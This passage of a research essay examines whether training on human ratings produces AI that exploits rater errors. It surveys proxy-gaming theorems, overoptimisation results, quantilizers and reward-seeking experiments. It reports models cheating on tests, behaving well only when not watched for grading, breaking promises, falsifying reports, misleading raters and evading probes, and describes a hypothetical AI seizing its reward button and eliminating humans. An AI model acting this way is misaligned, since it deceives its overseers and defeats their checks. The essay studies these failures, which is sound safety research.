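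These premises are plausible for a system far more capable than its raters, but not for a chatbot that can only recommend a restaurant. The raters' errors needn't be regular for a perfect maximiser, which could exploit a single freak misjudgement. But a real learner could predict only regular errors, such as people approving impressive designs they don't understand.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research on proxies as finding that the gap between score and quality widens under optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intentions. The system in the example fits this, since it has no wish to harm anyone. But the amount of search still matters, because the same raters and the same plans give a good result at 100 draws and a terrible one at a million.

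### Features that the rating leaves out

Raters might miss a harm because it affects something they don't see or weren't asked about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

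In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it maximises revenue and engagement alone, the total may at first rise to 20, with 5 points for each feature. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement have about 7.1 points each and the other two have none, which lowers the total to 14.1.

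This loss is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where an omitted feature can fall much further. They assume that value and resource use increase continuously with every feature, and that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than any level you choose (formally, the set of feasible states above each level is compact). Then, for any level of total value you choose, fully maximising an incomplete objective eventually pushes value below that level if at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. This holds whichever features the person mentions, as long as the objective always increases with them.

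The theorem supports the claim that optimisation can turn a small omission into a large loss. It applies to human ratings only if raters leave a feature out entirely. If they sometimes notice damage to that feature and mark the system down, their ratings depend on it, though perhaps far too weakly, and the theorem no longer guarantees a loss. It still applies to harms that no rater can detect.

Rewarding the wrong thing can be as harmful as omitting something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward $M$ for reaching its final goal and must then wait a very long time before it can try again. A proxy objective differs from the true one only by adding a reward of $M/20$ for each step the agent spends at a useful intermediate stage. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at that stage forever, because 20 steps there earn as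 much as the goal. People might make this kind of mistake if they gave an AI fundraiser a little credit for each day it kept money in the bank.

### How accurate would the ratings have to be?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which imperfect proxies are safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

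"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy gives points for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, which is worth more to the owner, so the proxy is hackable.

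Safety is much harder to achieve when policies can involve chance. Suppose three policies have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the worst and the best averages 5 on both measures. A system that switches from the coin toss to the middle policy raises its proxy score from 5 to 9 but lowers its true value from 5 to 1.

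Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the system can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The result still holds if the system considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But for a finite list of policies, there is always a useful but imperfect proxy that is unhackable.

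Human ratings would almost certainly fail the strict test, but the test counts any loss, however small. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to item 20, because it examines when a very capable maximiser of a fixed proxy must do disastrously badly. The agent knows its environment, and its objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. The paper defines catastrophe as falling below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, set no higher than the value that an agent knowing nothing about the world or people's wishes could achieve. An agent this ignorant is harmless because it is incompetent, like an untrained robot that falls over.

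They then bound the information $I$ about people's true preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\right).$$

The value $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and reflects how well the agent would do by maximising an objective unrelated to what people want. The divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. The number $p$ is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $p$ is small, any single safe outcome the designer names will probably be out of reach, so the designer must supply a long list of alternatives.

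With made-up values of $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about four million bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least four million comparisons, which a large company could afford. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far higher in practice. For an AI that maintains software, they suggest specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes.

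The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Anybody who knows that people dislike a deadly blackout in one city can guess what they think of one elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues also treat a version in which outcomes fall into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that this needn't help much if the outcomes in a group tend to be either all achievable or all unachievable. A model that had learned from human writing to avoid deaths of every kind would generalise between groups too, so neither theorem covers it. The value of I would need to be enormous only if there were still a great many harms that such a model couldn't recognise.

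### What the overoptimisation curves measured

Experiments with language models show quality rising and then falling as optimisation gets stronger. Gao and colleagues produced the best-known curves in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

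They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, this divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. The gold scores followed these formulas, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

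The term with $\alpha$ is the early gain, which the term with $\beta$ eventually reverses. With best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples and the return to the starting level at about 200 billion. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

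Later research has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new law that includes the amount of preference data. The law closely fits the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the peak the "hacking threshold" and argues that under broad conditions there is at most one. That can't be true of every proxy, because value could rise and fall several times as the score increases.

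These curves are weaker evidence for item 20 than they look. They measure the gap between a learned reward model and the gold model that stands in for the rater, and under item 20's assumption of perfect learning there is no such gap. If the small reward model had copied the gold model exactly, the two scores would have been identical and the gold score would never have fallen. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more data improved the gold scores. With human raters, the same improvements would make the reward model match people's judgements more closely, including their mistakes.

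The curves show that optimisation can find errors that depend on an answer's value. If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of value, the gold score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the features that most inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse. The same could be true of human judgement, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Penalties for drifting

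Under RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by $\tau$, the best policy has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in image generators:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Optimisation multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. A strong penalty (a large $\tau$) keeps this factor modest. In the example where one plan in a million is a disaster, $\tau=1$ gives a 1.3% chance of choosing a disaster, and halving $\tau$ raises it to 98.5%. Developers could therefore take a system from fairly safe to almost certain to fail with a change that looks like routine tuning.

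The problem is worse still when ratings are heavy-tailed. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the original model gives an answer rated above a million once in $10^{15}$ answers. Suppose a policy gives such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the original model. Its average rating is at least ten points higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0002, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

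*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this limits how far the score can rise for a given amount of drift. A disastrous answer with a merely good score could still occur.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the best gold score available at a given distance. Another approach is to correct the reward model during optimisation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing which answers to label for this purpose, and bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short. New labels from the same raters would still contain the raters' errors.

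### Choosing at random from the top

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a method that limits the risk from any rare action regardless of its score. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for instance weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, with probability proportional to its original weight.

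The guarantee takes one line. If an action has base probability $p$, its probability after the selection is at most $p/q$. An action with a base probability of one in a million, sampled from the top 1%, therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance:

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-2}}=10^{-4}.$$

It follows that if actions carry hidden costs, which are never negative, the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The table compares the two methods on the example with one disaster in a million plans:

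| Method | Average value when no disaster occurs | Chance of choosing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
| KL penalty, $\tau=1$ | 1.0 | 1.3% |
| KL penalty, $\tau=0.5$ | 2.0 | 98.5% |
| Unlimited search | not applicable | certain |

The quantilizer does much better here because a score of 10 earns a disaster no more extra probability than a score of 3.

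A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the assumption that people may forget to penalise some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. In the example of 10,000 ratings, 4% of the answers were confident falsehoods that raters approved. The bound for the top 1% is then 4% divided by 1%, or 400%, which gives no protection because it is above 100%. Quantilizers guard against rare disasters but not against the everyday biases that researchers have documented in ratings, although humanity has so far survived the mistakes people make every day.

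Repetition also weakens the bound. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. If the system quantilizes separately at each of ten steps in a plan, and each step can multiply an action's probability by 100, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extreme consequences.

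### The cost of holding back

The bound applies equally to brilliant plans. If people would think of a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% chooses it at most once in ten billion. A quantilizer therefore can't reliably produce what people would almost never do, though it can easily give them something like their own best work, which is valuable.

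Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy with restraint can be better than optimising it without limit or not optimising it at all. However tight the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some finite strength, beats the best uninformed policy, provided that the uninformed policies they start from are not all equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' law". It does not give developers a way to find the right strength, which may differ for each task.

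Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an alternative in which a person periodically replaces the robot's objective with one that includes whatever currently matters most. Value then improves at each step, as long as the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, and doesn't interfere with the updates. A system that already maximised a fixed rating would have a reason to interfere, so developers would have to build in that restraint from the start.

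Yudkowsky objects that restraint won't last. In items 4 and 5 of the list, he argues that a developer who builds only weak and safe systems doesn't stop others from building dangerous ones soon afterwards, and calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He thinks a safe system would have to be powerful enough to prevent that. His argument is about competition rather than human ratings, and governments or agreements between companies could change the incentives. But developers do have an incentive to optimise harder. In the table, moving from the top 1% of plans to the top 0.01% raises the average rating from about 2.7 to 4. It also multiplies the chance of disaster by 100, which the ratings don't reveal because raters give the disasters a 10.

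## Does training on ratings produce a system that pursues ratings?

The calculations about unlimited search assumed a system that looks for whatever raters would score highest, but training on ratings may not produce such a system. Ratings change a model's parameters only during training, which usually stops once developers release the model. If a released model still chose its actions for the ratings they would earn, it must have learned that goal, and training could have taught it a different one. The failure in item 20 would then depend on the kind of optimiser that training produces as well as on the raters.

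### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system without normally becoming its goal. For example, a robot might get a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early on it happens to grab a can and bin it, and training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. After many such updates, the robot has learned to reach for rubbish it sees. It can do this without having a concept of reward, let alone wanting reward.

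An agent that learns from experience can stay away from some situations, even ones it knows would be rewarding. Turner's example is addictive drugs. You may know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and avoid it for exactly that reason. If learning from reward always made reward the goal, you would be bound to end up an addict. Textbook theory seems to contradict Turner, because there are proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But one of these algorithms, value iteration, goes through every situation and keeps a table of how good each one is. A large reward raises the value of the situations that lead to it, then of the situations that lead to those, until choosing the highest-valued situations leads to the reward.

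In related essays, Turner traces the danger to agents that choose plans by how well a grader would score them. Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard at school. He might come to care about working hard, or about his mother judging that he works hard. She has the same blind spots in both cases, but he gains from exploiting them only if he cares about her judgement, and then he finds more ways to fool her as he gets cleverer. If he cares about the work, he has no reason to fool her, because that doesn't get the work done.

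Item 20 describes a system that pursues high ratings. In Turner's view, this goal puts the system in conflict with its raters from the start, and their errors only determine how it defeats them. This is a good reason to blame the optimiser.

However, a son who cares about more than his mother's opinion can still pick up her mistakes. If she praises neat handwriting when she means to praise effort, he may grow up caring about handwriting. Raters who reward flattery can give a model a habit of flattering people, whether or not it pursues ratings. But a habit mostly repeats the errors that raters made during training, while a system that pursues ratings also looks for new errors, which include the hidden disasters that make unlimited search so dangerous.

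### People learned from crude rewards too

Turner makes a similar reply to item 19, the claim that nobody knows how to make a system care about particular things in the world. People come to care about such things even though they learn partly from crude rewards such as the taste of food. Children stay excited about animals after learning that animals consist of cells, and physicists still love their families. What people come to care about isn't random either, since parents don't worry that a child will grow up to care about door hinges.

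This is decent evidence that a learner with crude rewards can form goals about the world beyond its senses, but much weaker evidence that anybody can choose those goals. If we treat evolution as the designer, it failed to make people pursue genetic fitness, as Yudkowsky points out in item 16. Turner answers that people couldn't have learned that goal, because reward strengthens only thoughts that a person has, and people think about food and other people long before they think about genetic fitness. That is encouraging for developers who want a model to pursue something it learns about early. But they need a way to steer a system towards a particular goal, such as cooperating with people, and human childhood shows only that the outcome is fairly predictable.

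Christiano also considers evolution a weak analogy, because developers can shape training on purpose. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* suggests animal breeding as a better one. Christiano thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, those humans would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, the process might not break down until the humans' abilities were far beyond current ones.

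There is now some evidence that developers can train a model to behave in a chosen way and that the change carries over to new subjects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, mixing a small share of this data into a model's normal training. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, flattery, cheating and other behaviour. Training on health data alone also improved results outside health. It is harder to infer the model's goals from these results, because a model that had learned to give graders what they want might improve on many of the same benchmarks.

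### When a system would want the reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way human brains do, thinks such a system could easily come to want reward. *Reward button alignment* imagines an AI that gets its reward when a person presses a button. Byrnes expects it to want button presses if it meets a few conditions:

- It already understands the world fairly well.
- It has experienced the reward a few times.
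- It sees the button go down just before each reward.
- It has no stronger drives.

It wouldn't need millions of presses, just as you need only one delicious meal at a restaurant to plan your way back there.

For a while, people could get useful work out of this AI by promising to press the button. Once it could seize the button or manipulate them, it would do that instead of working, and it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans so that they couldn't interfere. One reader objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a smarter system might try to remove the craving. Byrnes replied that people have many other drives that compete with the drug, and that the plan removes those drives from the AI.

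Yudkowsky also predicts this ending, but Byrnes derives it from a list of design choices. If the developers hid the button and gave feedback out of the AI's sight, the AI would have no button press to fixate on, and it might find sending a good email satisfying. Byrnes still expects that version to go badly, for a reason that applies to ratings in general.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. Ratings of a model's outputs fit this description. A penalty for lying is then really a penalty for getting caught. To put made-up numbers on it, suppose an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth and a detected lie costs five. If raters catch a lie with probability $c$, lying gains on average

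$$(1-c)-5c = 1-6c.$$

The policy with the highest reward lies except where raters catch more than one lie in six. A penalty of 99 points lowers that threshold to one in a hundred, but the best policy still lies where raters won't notice.

Turner could accept this arithmetic. A system can learn to lie selectively without wanting reward, because each successful lie strengthens the habit. On Byrnes's argument, then, the failure lies partly in the environment, because long training on visible behaviour pushes a system towards exploiting what raters can't see, whatever it wants at first.

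Byrnes, though, looks for the remedy in the training process and takes human social instincts as a model. In one of his thought experiments, an all-powerful being offers to vaporise a planet of happy aliens and give your spouse a bubble tea, and nobody will ever know. Byrnes would refuse, and so would most people. He thinks the brain rewards people partly for what they are thinking, for instance when they imagine how someone they admire would see them, so a bad act can feel bad even if nobody finds out.

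An AI counterpart would need rewards that depend on what happens inside the model. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports an early attempt by Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of AI models. Researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. When only correct answers earned a reward, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then added a penalty based on a probe of the models' internal activity, and says the technique sharply reduces cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of leading systems. Byrnes's worry also applies to probes, since a model penalised for the thoughts a probe detects can still have thoughts the probe misses.

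Byrnes also warns that training can fit a system's motives to its reward too closely. An AI whose reward includes human feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Developers could stop adjusting its motives before that point, but Byrnes thinks simply stopping early is too crude and leaves the system to apply half-formed goals to new situations.

### Many goals that look the same in training

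In Agreement 15, Christiano accepts Turner's main point that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally produce one that is internally motivated by reward. He adds that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to score as well as it could in training, because scoring well preserves its influence over the world. For example, an AI that cared only about proving theorems might please its graders so that training didn't replace this goal with another.

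This makes Turner's point less reassuring for very capable systems. An AI with almost any goal would then exploit the raters' errors during training, at least where doing so earned the highest ratings. Differences between goals would appear only once ratings no longer affected the AI, and developers couldn't predict them from its training record.

Christiano now seems more worried about reward itself. In lectures from November 2026, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. The lectures were published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This doesn't strictly contradict Agreement 15, which is only that training doesn't generally have this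 result.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the choice between wanting reward and wanting something unrelated is too narrow. Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related goals are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. For example, a model might want to be the version that developers release. Like a model that wants reward, it would usually try to please raters, but it would have no interest in a reward button after its release.

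### Cheating is not the same as wanting reward

Models often cheat on tasks, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. People usually call this reward hacking. Turner argued in 2025 that the reward hacking seen so far doesn't show that reward is the models' goal, because in nearly every case the model had found an unintended solution to a task rather than pursued reward for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues make the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They point out that a model could learn to add a command that skips difficult tests without having any general drive for reward.

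Cheating can increase even when no rating is wrong. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model attempted tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers discarded every answer that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, leaving out the encouragement to cheat. The model then cheated more than before. Its honest answers still contained reasoning about how to cheat, and it apparently learned from this reasoning.

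Item 20 can't account for this result, because the ratings contained no errors to learn. The fault came from how the researchers produced and reused the answers, which is part of training. One could reply that the ratings covered only outcomes, and that a rater who also read the reasoning would have objected to it. That is fair, but it widens "error" to include everything a rater wasn't asked to judge.

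*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) shows why developers may overlook such habits. In its four controlled environments, models learned to look safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored well on automatic metrics, and to change a score they had access to. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

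### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model is trying to please its grader, researchers have to change what it believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models may suspect a test. In one trial, a model decided to side with users on the grounds that graders would reward this.

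Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs through further training on thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbook passages. One copy of a model was trained on documents implying that the grader liked single quotation marks in computer code and that users liked double ones. Another copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Either style works equally well, so if both copies follow the grader, they are responding to their beliefs about the grader. The users' preference had to conflict with the grader's because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it as well, and adopt the style to please them.

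The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three harder sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, perhaps because the underlying model already tended to please graders.

They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on, though this trend was clear on some sets and weak or uncertain on others. Their preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively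 little.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test for honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

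| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold in the early version and about 68-fold in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty scored well, so it might have passed an ordinary honesty test.

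Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So a model can cheat without seeking reward, though in these models cheating and reward-seeking increased together.

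These results count against any strong version of Turner's claim, because one real training run made a model's behaviour depend more on what it believed its grader preferred. They don't show that approval was the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, so a model that pleased its grader as a means to something else, as Agreement 15 describes, would get the same result. The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic program that scores code, so the study is less direct evidence about human raters.

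A first attempt to repeat the finding in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on checkable tasks. The attempt was a project for a training course, so it shouldn't carry too much weight, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not have this effect on every model.

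Reward-seeking may also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks. When nothing suggested grading, it did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view. The question of whether this model "wants reward" has no single answer, because it pursued the grade only when there were signs that it would be graded.

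### Why the habit might spread

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. It can also describe reinforcement learning, which strengthens some of a model's attempts at a task more than others. If $z$ is the level of a trait in an attempt and $w$ is how strongly training reproduces that attempt, then

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

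The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when the trait is more common in attempts that score well. The other term measures how the trait changes as it passes from one round to the next.

Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, and nothing else changes, the share of attempts that include such thinking rises to 11.8% after one round and to about 81% after twenty. The share would rise just as fast if the thinking merely tended to occur in attempts that succeeded for some other reason.

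*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model that was learning to solve school maths problems. It tracked three features of the model's internal activity. At the start, one correlated with high reward, one with low reward and one with neither. The initial correlation predicted the direction of change, but the size and course of the change varied between features. The equation accounted accurately for these changes, which supports its use for tracking change during training, though a feature measured on maths problems is very different from a desire for reward.

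Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a broader framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training multiplies the strength of each habit that is useful in that round by 1.2, and tricks for particular tasks start out 1,000 times as strong as the habit of working out what the grader wants. After 100 rounds on one task, that task's trick is still 1,000 times as strong. If developers instead spread the 100 rounds evenly over ten tasks, each trick is useful in only ten rounds and grows about sixfold. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all ten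 tasks, so that habit grows in all 100 rounds and ends up about 13,000 times as strong as any of the tricks.

The example assumes that what a model learns about graders in one task carries over fully to the next. A reader of *Physics of RL* noted that reward-seeking has an advantage only if it transfers to new tasks better than the model learns the skills specific to each one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that starting tendencies also matter, because strategies that a model already tends to try get more chances to earn reward and so are reinforced further. A developer who made honest problem-solving common before reinforcement learning began might get a different system from the same rewards.

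### Different models in the same situation

One can also compare how different models behave in the same situation. In the promise test, both versions of o3 faced the same task after training on the same fictional documents. When the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, the late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one. Højmark and colleagues also note that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

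Both versions of o3 had the same opportunity to cheat, so opportunity can't explain the gap between them. The outcome in this test depended heavily on which system was acting. If every trained system exploited whatever weaknesses it met, the two rates would have been much closer.

The comparison shows less clearly where the difference came from. The late version had more reinforcement learning, and the tasks and graders used in that training are part of the environment. Graders that caught more cheating might have produced a different system. A low rate of cheating can also mislead, because a model might cheat less when it recognises a test and expects the grader to punish cheating.

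Neither version was the perfect maximiser in item 20. Two systems that perfectly maximised the score would both break the promise in every run if that earned the top score, and keep it in every run if honesty did, however their developers had trained them. The late version, at 87% and 9%, came closer to this pattern than the early one, so differences in training may matter less among systems that are very good at pursuing a score.

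## Have models trained on human approval exploited their raters?

Training can teach a model to exploit its raters whether or not their approval is its goal, but the o3 experiments can't show how often this happens with human raters, because the grader was a program. To find out, researchers need approval from people, or from models of people, and an independent measure of quality. If approval rises and quality doesn't, training has exploited errors in the raters' judgement.

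### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model got a long passage and a question about it, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle.

People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

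After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, but the models were hardly more often right. The raters had become worse at spotting mistakes:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
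| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the top row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points but their overall approval rose by only 6, so they probably also rejected more of the right answers.

Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more varied tests. But the programs had become harder to read, so raters had to rely on those tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The version written before training passed 58.3% of them, but its mistake was easy to find. When answering questions about the passages, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and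 backed it with selected quotations or invented statistics.

The raters' limited checking was predictable. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This makes the programming result less surprising, because the reward checked programs about as little as the raters did. Still, the trained model's programs also passed tests that the raters wrote after training. The Chatbot Arena result doesn't have this complication, because its reward model learned from ordinary users' votes.

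When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Rewarding the raters' mistakes therefore caused much of the damage. That supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on the environment, but it also means developers can avoid much of this failure wherever they have an answer key. Raters might also have done better with an hour for each program, but the researchers didn't vary the time limit.

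These results bear more directly on item 20 than the overoptimisation curves do, because Wen and colleagues measured how far raters depart from the truth rather than how far a reward model departs from its rater. They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, although a similar one had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

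### Flattery in the ratings

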